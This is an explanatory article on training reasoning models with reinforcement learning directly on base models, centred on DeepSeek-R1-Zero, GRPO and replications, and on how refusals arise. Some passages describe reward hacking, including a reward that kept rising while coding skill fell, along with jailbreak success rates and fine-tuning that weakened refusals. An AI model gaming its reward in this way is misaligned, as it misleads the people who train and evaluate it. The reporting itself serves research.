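# Reinforcement learning directly on base models: how common it is and how safe the resulting reasoning models are

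## Base models, post-training and where refusals normally come from

Large language models are trained in stages. The longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. This produces a base model, also called a base checkpoint (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training). All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example responses. For models meant to reason, it usually ends with reinforcement learning (RL), where the model writes its own responses, each response gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Zero RL skips the steps in between and applies RL directly to the base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and many academic groups have since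 trained models the same way.

Zero RL skips the part of training where a model normally learns to refuse harmful requests. It therefore matters how common the method is and how the resulting models behave, both when people ask for something dangerous and in training setups that reward cheating. Much of the evidence on behaviour comes from models that had additional training before RL, so each experiment has to be interpreted in light of its starting checkpoint.

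### What a base model does with a question

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which means giving as much probability as possible to each token $x_t$ that actually follows the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula separates questions from answers, or good advice from bad. DeepSeek's base model went through 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, from web pages and e-books, according to the DeepSeek-AI Team (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

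When someone types a question into a base model, the model continues the text. If the text looks like an exam sheet, the most likely continuation may be another exam question. If it looks like a forum post, the continuation may be another user's reply, helpful or rude. Sometimes the most likely continuation is an answer, so the model gives one.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) describes how Olmo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, responded to this problem: if t(x) = 3 − g(x) and g(x) = √x, what is t(g(16))? The model began with a full stop. It then wrote a tip on how to type a square root and an instruction that the answer should be a single number, as if the question sheet were still being written. After that it started to reason, and it reached the correct answer, 1, after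 1,621 tokens. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, the same base model got 42% right, and the version that went through zero RL got 75%.

More surprisingly, the base model often refused harmful requests. Wang and colleagues put the label "User" before each request and "Assistant" after it, which made an assistant's reply the natural continuation. When asked how to commit a massacre, the base model refused in all eight attempts, with the familiar "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." Across 200 unsafe requests, it refused 56.3% of the time, produced harmful content 27.3% of the time, and did neither in the remaining sixth or so of its replies. It also refused 5.5% of 250 safe requests whose wording resembled that of unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

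So base models do sometimes refuse. The LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) made the same point earlier with three smaller or older models, which refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The post used a crude method, counting refusals by looking for stock phrases, and some of the responses it counted were not principled objections. LLaMA 1 7B, for example, often said it did not understand or was not able to help. Gemma 2 9B, another of the three, mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the prompt format was changed.

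A base model seems to refuse when a refusal is the likely next thing for an assistant to write, partly because its pretraining text contains assistants refusing. A different framing of the prompt can change that prediction, and post-training makes refusals more reliable.

### What each stage of post-training adds

An instruct model has been post-trained to follow instructions, usually with some safety training. Two model families show the usual route, because their developers published the data for every stage. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) started from its developers' own. Both went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference training, then reinforcement learning.

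SFT uses the same training objective as pretraining but on different text. Each example pairs a prompt with a response, and the model learns to predict the response. This turns a model that continues text into one that answers prompts. How much SFT has to teach the model is open to debate. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, proposed that pretraining already gives a model much of the ability to understand instructions, and tested the idea by fine-tuning on responses with the instructions removed.

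Most models are also first trained to refuse during SFT. In these recipes, safety training is mostly a category of data within the other steps. About 111,000 of the 939,344 prompts in Tülu 3's SFT set, or 12%, concern safety or other cases where the model should not comply. In the SFT set for Olmo 3 Think 7B, the reasoning version of the smaller Olmo 3 model, the figure is about 90,000 out of 2.27 million, or 4%. The same set has only 290 "identity" prompts, which train the model to present itself as Olmo.

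A model must learn which requests to answer as well as which to refuse, since a model that refuses everything is useless. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) give the example of a model that should refuse a question about how to shoot someone but answer one about where to shoot a good photo. They found that refusal statements in the training data lead models to rely on alarming words. Training only on the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level.

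Preference training comes next. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Older recipes did this with a separate reward model trained on human rankings. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. This stage also includes safety prompts, which made up roughly 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3 Think.

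The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert and colleagues introduced. A program checks the result and sets the reward. In the mathematics part of DeepSeek's training, a response earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to check. This kind of score is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the result. For the square-root problem above, any response whose final answer is 1 earns the full reward, even if its reasoning is wrong or mixes languages.

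RLVR can still teach a model to follow instructions that a program can check. On a test of precise instructions, such as writing a required number of paragraphs, Olmo 3 Think 7B's score rose from 75.9 to 88.2 during its RL stage. But that stage did not target refusals. Its roughly 105,000 prompts cover instruction following, mathematics, coding and general chat, with no safety category.

The safety scores after each stage only partly fit this picture. A higher score means a safer model, and the two families' scores are best not compared with each other.

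| Model | After SFT | After preference training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8, then 83.6 after a longer run |

In Tülu 3, the safety average peaks straight after SFT and falls somewhat with later training, as one would expect if SFT teaches safe behaviour. In the Olmo 3 reasoning models, safety instead rises with later training, and the 32B model gained almost 15 points when Ettinger and colleagues extended its RL run from 750 to 2,300 steps. The RL data has no safety category, but its chat portion may explain the gain. Some of the chat prompts come from Tülu 3's SFT data, and another language model grades the answers for quality, so a bad reply to a harmful request could well get a lower score,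 which would not happen if the reward only checked mathematics.

### What zero RL leaves out, and the starting points people confuse with it

Zero RL is RLVR applied directly to a base model without SFT first, and the result is called a zero model. The DeepSeek-AI Team skipped SFT partly because, they argue, responses written by people often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates those responses may explore fewer ways of reasoning.

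A zero run on mathematics gives the model prompts like the square-root problem and scores each answer 1 or 0. The massacre request is never among the prompts, and the run includes no example refusals, no rankings of one response above another, and no scores for handling such a request. The zero model therefore responds to it as the base model did, unless training on mathematics happens to change that behavior.

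In papers about "R1-style" training, RL starts from at least four kinds of model, each of which has been trained differently on the two questions before RL begins.

| Starting point | The square-root problem | The massacre request |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No direct lesson; similar problems occur in the pretraining text | No direct lesson; refusals and violent material both occur in the pretraining text |
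| Base model with a cold start | Worked examples with readable reasoning | Nothing, if the examples cover only mathematics and code |
| Instruct model | Solutions to imitate, often with better and worse versions to compare | Refusals to imitate, often with better and worse replies to compare |
| Distilled model | A stronger model's full reasoning | The stronger model's reply, if the trainers included such requests |

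The first row also needs a caveat, because a developer can put safety lessons into pretraining itself. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models that had safety reflections mixed into their pretraining. A jailbreak test, which tries to trick a model into complying, succeeded against these models 2.9% of the time, or 1.0% in a second variant, compared with 9.9% for an ordinary base model. The term "base" therefore describes a model's training stage, not the content of its pretraining text.

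An instruct model already refuses harmful requests, but further training may weaken this behavior. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 cases in which safety-trained models were fine-tuned further on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. These runs show that starting from a safe model does not guarantee a safe result, but they did not use RLVR, so they cannot establish what RLVR does to an instruct model.

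Distillation means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's output, here its reasoning. A distilled model may have had no RL at all, though distillation is often grouped with zero RL because both produce small models that reason at length. OpenThinker3 7B, which had only SFT, scores 31.6 on the Olmo 3 safety tests, and a 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scores 54.0. Olmo 3 Think 7B scores 65.8 after SFT, which also used stronger models' reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1's replies to the safety prompts. The comparison is loose because these models started from different checkpoints, but the most likely explanation for the gap is whether the training set contained safety prompts.

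A cold start, sometimes called a warm start, is a round of SFT on a base model before RL begins. It causes the most confusion because DeepSeek used one for DeepSeek-R1 but not for the similarly named R1-Zero, and released both models to the public together. To make the cold-start data, the team took thousands of reasoning prompts, had R1-Zero answer each one several times, and kept the readable responses with correct answers. Another DeepSeek model then tidied up the language, and human annotators checked the results. DeepSeek did this mainly to improve the product, since users prefer reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud and stays in one language.

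That alone would have taught R1 little about massacres. But R1 also went through a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, some of them about how the model describes itself. Its RL data included 12,000 questions on harmlessness, and a separate reward model scored the answers. Because DeepSeek-R1 had this safety training, its safety results are weak evidence about R1-Zero.

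## How DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained and what it could do

R1-Zero's training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and ran for 10,400 updates.

### One training step

Each question first goes into a fixed template, which the DeepSeek-AI Team reproduce in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant in which the assistant thinks first and then answers, with each part inside its own pair of tags. The question follows, and the text ends where the assistant's reply should begin.

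The team left out any advice on how to reason, such as an instruction to check the work, to see what RL would produce without it. But the template is still a strong hint to a base model, much like the "User" and "Assistant" labels in Wang and colleagues' refusal test.

The model writes 16 answers to each question. It picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the answers differ. A program then gives each answer two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depends on the final result, and the format reward depends on whether the reasoning is inside its tags.

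The paper's supplement lists about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The method of checking answers differs for each kind. For a programming problem, the checker runs the model's code on a set of test cases. For a multiple-choice question, the right option earns the full reward, even if the model guessed.

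The next task is to turn rewards into an update. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If a group of $G$ answers earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

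Suppose the model writes 8 answers to the square-root problem from the previous section, all in the right format, and 2 of them reach the correct answer, 1. The format reward is the same for all 8, so it cancels out, leaving only the accuracy reward. The mean accuracy reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update therefore makes the 2 correct answers more likely and the 6 wrong ones less likely.

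If all 8 answers are correct or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore needs questions that the model solves only some of the time. A rare success has a large effect. If only 1 answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87.

The advantages then go into the objective that training maximises:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

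Here $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the current model assigns to answer $o_i$ for question $q$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same probability under the version that generated the answer. The two versions differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches of 512, and updated the model after each batch. By the last batch, the model had been updated 15 times since generating the answers.

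The ratio $\rho_i$ measures that change, and clipping limits how much one set of answers can change the model. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, a correct answer to the square-root problem stops having any effect once it is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it, and a wrong answer does once it is 20% less likely. In the first RL stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a correct answer could become 11 times as likely before the limit applied. The team found that a low limit discards the learning signal from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

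The last term is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model:

$$D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1.$$

This is zero when the two models give the answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the current model gives an answer twice the probability that the reference model does, $D_i$ is about 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the penalty is about 0.0002, which is tiny compared with an advantage of 1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the model's drift over a few hundred steps, but after the first replacement it no longer measured distance from DeepSeek-V3-Base. There is no reason to expect it to have preserved the base model's habits, including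 any tendency to refuse, over the whole run.

Some later work drops the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics. That paper also applies the clipping to each token separately instead of to the whole answer.

GRPO's main benefit is that it takes less memory and effort than the older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO usually trains a second model of similar size, called a value model, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. This prediction is hard when the reward depends only on the final result and the model may reverse its reasoning halfway through. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO needs many answers per question because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its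 group. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO's performance after careful tuning.

### What R1-Zero learned

The team tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%.

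Most of the improvement came on harder problems. On a standard set of 500 competition problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it climbed from about 55% to 90% over the full training run.

R1-Zero beat the finished R1 on some tests. It scored 75.8% to R1's 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.1% to R1's 78.8% on China's national high-school mathematics olympiad. R1 was much better at programming, with a rating of 2,029 on the competition site Codeforces to R1-Zero's 1,444. Those ratings put R1 ahead of about 96% of human participants and R1-Zero ahead of about 80%.

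ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gives independent scores on ARC-AGI-1, a test of adapting to new kinds of problem. R1-Zero scored 14%, close to R1's 15.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5%. R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per problem, almost twice as many as R1. ARC Prize needed help from two hosting companies to run the test, because hardly any provider offered R1-Zero.

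R1-Zero was worse than its base model at following precise instructions, scoring 46.6% on the IFEval test compared with 58.6% for DeepSeek-V3-Base. The reward covered a single format and no other instructions, so nothing in training protected this skill. Training on correct answers can therefore worsen behaviour that the reward does not measure. This is a concern for safety, although following formatting instructions is different from refusing harmful requests.

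R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although training did not directly reward length. Longer reasoning gave the model more chances to find mistakes and try another approach, so longer answers were more often correct and training reinforced them. The team counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found 5 to 7 times as many as at the start of training. Part of that increase may come from the answers being longer.

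DeepSeek-R1-Zero almost never used the word "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more often after step 8,000. In DeepSeek's best-known example, an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

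At step 8,200, the trainers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The higher limit may explain some of the late rise in the model's use of "wait". The final scores also partly result from this change, as well as from the model's steady learning.

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that is about $202,000. R1-Zero wrote roughly 5.3 million answers during training, so each cost about 4 cents, including the cost of updating the model. The later stages for R1 brought the total to $294,000. Zero RL is this cheap only for a developer that already has a capable base model. These sums leave out DeepSeek's base model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

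### How the published account changed

DeepSeek first described R1-Zero in the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, and a revised preprint with much of the same material followed in January 2026. Readers may therefore find two sets of scores for R1-Zero.

| R1-Zero's score | January 2025 preprint | *Nature* version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.0% | 77.9% |
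| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 75.8% |
| 500 competition problems | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,444 |

Only the AIME and GPQA scores differ. If DeepSeek had switched to a better checkpoint, the programming scores would probably have changed too, so the team may have rerun only some of the tests.

The preprint compared R1-Zero mainly with OpenAI's o1 models, while the *Nature* version compares it with human competitors. It also adds the training run's settings and cost, details of the data, and a safety report on R1. According to Scientific American, the team responded to peer reviewers by clarifying the training data and the model's safety, and by describing the model in less human terms.

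The account of R1's cold-start data also changed. The preprint mentions several methods the team explored, including prompting models with worked examples and collecting R1-Zero's outputs. The supplement describes a fuller process, covered in the previous section, that starts with R1-Zero's answers.

### Why DeepSeek skipped examples and learned rewards

The team skipped SFT because they saw gaps in human-written solutions and because they wanted to isolate the effect of RL. If the model had first imitated worked solutions, nobody could have told whether it learned to check its work from RL or from the examples.

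DeepSeek also chose to score reasoning with rules instead of a learned reward model. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts this with earlier uses of RL to make chatbots helpful, where the reward depended on people's subjective preferences.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning mainly because of reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Any learned reward model makes some mistakes, and over thousands of updates, RL can find responses that the reward model overrates and make them more common. Retraining the reward model to fix this takes more computing power and complicates the process.

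The supplement gives an example from DeepSeek's own work, a reward model for helpfulness built from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also matched the lengths of the winning and losing responses so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones. Yet when they trained a language model against this reward model, the reward kept rising over about 700 steps while the language model's performance on Codeforces problems fell.

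DeepSeek interprets this as reward hacking. The result fits that explanation, but it does not rule out the simpler one that a model trained to be helpful in conversation might lose some programming skill even if the helpfulness scores were accurate. A stronger test would have been to ask people whether the responses were getting more helpful. The example is not evidence that R1-Zero hacked its own rewards, because R1-Zero never trained on such a reward and the supplement does not name the checkpoint that this run started from.

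The team also tried scoring each reasoning step instead of only the result. They found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and using a learned model to score the steps again created a risk of reward hacking. An outcome reward avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the steps.

Rules can also be flawed. If a set of test cases misses a bug, for example, a program with that bug earns the same reward as a correct one. DeepSeek argues that rules are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, not that they are impossible to exploit.

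### The stages that turned R1-Zero into R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but it sometimes mixed Chinese and English and did badly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages, alternating between SFT and RL.

After the cold start on edited R1-Zero answers, DeepSeek trained the model with RL on reasoning problems, much as it had trained R1-Zero, but with an extra reward for staying in one language.

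The team then used the resulting model to write a larger training set. They sampled several responses to each reasoning question, kept the correct ones and removed those that were hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. About 200,000 more examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and some of these came from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data.

DeepSeek went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on this set. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this stage as continuing from the RL checkpoint, but the preprint and the supplement both name the base model. R1 is not a further-trained copy of R1-Zero, and what it inherited from R1-Zero came through text.

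The final stage was another round of RL lasting 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for reasoning questions and used two learned reward models for general questions, one for helpfulness and one for safety. To train the safety model, it collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The helpfulness model scored only the final summary shown to the user, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well.

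The table gives scores after each of these stages, with R1-Zero for comparison. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are DeepSeek's names for the intermediate versions of R1. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's response over a standard competitor's.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
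| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL with general and safety rewards | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

These scores give mixed support to the idea that SFT limits exploration. Dev2, which had a cold start followed by RL on reasoning, did worse than R1-Zero on AIME and GPQA but better on Codeforces. The comparison is also loose, because the two models were trained with different rewards and DeepSeek did not design the runs as a controlled test.

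The helpfulness data came mainly from the 200,000 general examples and the final RL stage. The clearest safety training came very late. DeepSeek used the general questions and learned rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. Some refusals may also have come earlier from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data, although the supplement does not list safety as a category of that data.

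Even 400 steps seem to have changed how R1 responds. Its accuracy on a Chinese test of factual knowledge fell from 66.9% to 63.7% in the final stage. In the preprint, the team say R1 did poorly on this test because it refused some questions after safety training, and estimate that it could have scored over 70% without that training.

### Passing the reasoning on

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. These distilled models had SFT but no RL. Five started from base models made by Alibaba's Qwen team or by Meta. The largest started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained.

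The team also ran zero RL on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, to test whether a smaller model could discover the same reasoning for itself. After more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The distilled version of the same base model, which was trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning, scored 72.6% and also did better on science and programming. Distillation was the cheaper and more effective way for a developer to get a small reasoning model.

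Smaller models gave less consistent results. In early trials, a model with 7 billion parameters and another with 16 billion made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their answers grew longer but repetitive. Zero RL did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruct version. What a model had learned in pretraining therefore probably mattered as well as its size.

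DeepSeek collected the 800,000 examples used to train the distilled models before R1's final RL stage, so the reasoning in them came from a model that had not yet trained on the safety reward. A distilled model may reason much like R1 without having gone through the stage where R1 learned the most about when to refuse.

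## Replications on open models, and what the base model already contained

DeepSeek's trials of zero RL on small models gave mixed results, and nobody outside the company could inspect the data behind DeepSeek-V3-Base. Other groups have since repeated the method on models that anyone can download, a few of which have public pretraining data. They confirm that zero RL raises mathematics scores but disagree about how much of the improvement comes from RL and how much the base model could already do. It is also unclear how much RL contributes to a zero model's refusals, because the model may have learned them in pretraining.

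### Ten base models, one recipe

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero RL to ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The training problems came from the public collections GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), which the team sorted into easy, medium and hard sets of about 8,000 each. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with no reward for format. The team used the same training settings for every model.

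All ten models improved, by between 9 and 22 points on average across six mathematics tests. The table shows six of them.

| Base model | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.1-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 |

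The averages don't show how much the gains differed between easy and hard tests. Zero RL helped the weaker models mostly with problems they could already sometimes solve. Llama-3.1-8B's score on grade-school problems rose from 39.7% to 79.2%, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at 0.2% over 32 attempts per problem. On AIME, Mistral-Small-24B rose from 0.5% to 13.1% and Qwen-2.5-32B from 4.5% to 27.2%.

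This fits how GRPO works, since the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. When the team trained Mistral-v0.1-7B on the hard set, its answers grew longer without getting more accurate, and training broke down. Qwen-2.5-7B, in contrast, ended up with lower accuracy and shorter answers when the training sets were easier.

A strict format rule also hurt performance. In one comparison, models lost a point whenever they failed to put their final answer in a box. Llama-3.1-8B often broke this rule at first, so it lost points even for correct answers, and it never learned to solve the problems. Qwen-2.5-7B could follow the rule from the start but still did worse later in training.

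To see whether the models' reasoning had changed, the team used GPT-4o to label four habits in the models' answers: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and listing cases. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of answers to about 50%. In one example, the trained model substituted its solution back into the original expression, found that it failed, and wrote "let's try another possibility". Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B had these habits before training and changed little, though their scores rose too.

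Longer answers did not always mean better reasoning. Mistral-v0.1-7B produced long answers, but they were incoherent and mixed languages, and many ran into the length limit.

The same project tested DeepSeek's reason for skipping SFT. The team fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions and then started RL from the versions saved after 100 and 500 steps. Both versions began RL well ahead of the base model but finished behind it, and the 500-step version finished further behind. Both versions also verified their work less often.

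This is better evidence than DeepSeek's own comparison of R1-Zero with Dev2, because these runs differed only in the amount of SFT. But the worked solutions were short, while DeepSeek's cold start used long reasoning with checks and corrections, so the result is weak evidence about whether the cold start limited R1's performance.

### What base models do before any RL

The self-reflection in R1-Zero's "aha moment" also appears in base models, before any RL. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH questions to several base models, including R1-Zero's own, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Nearly all of them reflected on their work in some answers. In one, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

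So RL made an existing behavior more common in R1-Zero. The same may have happened in Mistral-Small-24B, starting from a lower rate. RL can only reinforce what a model sometimes writes, and a behavior that appears in one answer in several hundred would look like 0% in a small sample.

Liu and colleagues also found that a base model's score depends heavily on the template around the question. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests, before any RL:

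| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 38.2 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero template | 0.0 |

A study that starts RL with a poor template will report a large gain, even if the model mostly learns to handle the template. This probably explains some of the gains in the replications, especially for Qwen models.

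The same paper offers another explanation for why answers grow longer during training. The usual form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, $|o_i|$. Before clipping, each token in answer $i$ therefore gets a push of

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}.$$

In the earlier square-root example, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. A wrong answer of 100 tokens therefore gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets only 0.00058. Because longer wrong answers are penalized less per token, wrong answers tend to grow. Among correct answers, short ones get a larger reward per token, so training favors shorter ones.

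Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second bias, toward questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. When 1 answer in 16 is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the division multiplies the advantages by about 4. When half are correct, it multiplies them by 2.

The paper's correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group's average, so a correct answer to the square-root problem gets +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. With this change, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer, and accuracy did not drop. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

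The length bias probably doesn't fully explain why zero models write longer answers. Zeng and colleagues used a version of GRPO that gives every token in a group equal weight, and answers still got longer in nine of their ten models. It is also unclear how much the bias affected R1-Zero, because the objective DeepSeek published for that model does not divide by length.

### Open data, and RL before pretraining has finished

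Most of these replications used base models whose developers did not publish the pretraining data, which makes it hard to check whether a model had already seen the test problems. If it had, a higher score after RL may reflect memorization. Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 RL-Zero to address this problem. It starts from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, whose training data is public, and comes in five versions: mathematics, code, precise instructions, general chat, and a mix of all four.

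For mathematics, the team combined four public problem collections. In the larger ones, they kept one problem from each cluster of similar problems. They removed problems that overlapped with the pretraining data or the tests, along with any that the base model solved eight times out of eight. About 13,300 problems remained. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose sharply in the first couple hundred steps and slowly after that. The mixed version improved in every area, but by less than the versions trained on one area.

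The five versions differ in how useful they are for studying safety. The mathematics and code versions are rewarded only for results that a program can check. The chat prompts come from the RL data for Olmo 3 Think, where a language model grades the replies, so the chat and mixed versions may have received some feedback on how an assistant should behave.

The Olmo team also used zero RL to compare two early base models with different data in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses a smaller and better selection of text. When a model had too little reasoning data in midtraining, its answers did not get longer during RL, and it did not learn to backtrack or check its work. Whether a zero model comes to resemble R1-Zero therefore depends partly on its pretraining data.

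*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applies RL before pretraining has finished. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL.

After 4 billion tokens, RL alone raised accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%. From about 10 billion tokens on, it beat SFT alone and matched SFT followed by RL, even though the model had never trained on the worked solutions. On the harder MATH problems, RL alone added 5 to 10 points but remained less accurate than the other two methods.

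In the earliest results, some runs improved a lot between 4 and 10 billion tokens and others not at all, depending only on the random seed. The 18% comes from the best of four runs. Two runs had almost identical training rewards but diverging test scores, so a rising reward did not show that the model had learned to reason.

### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

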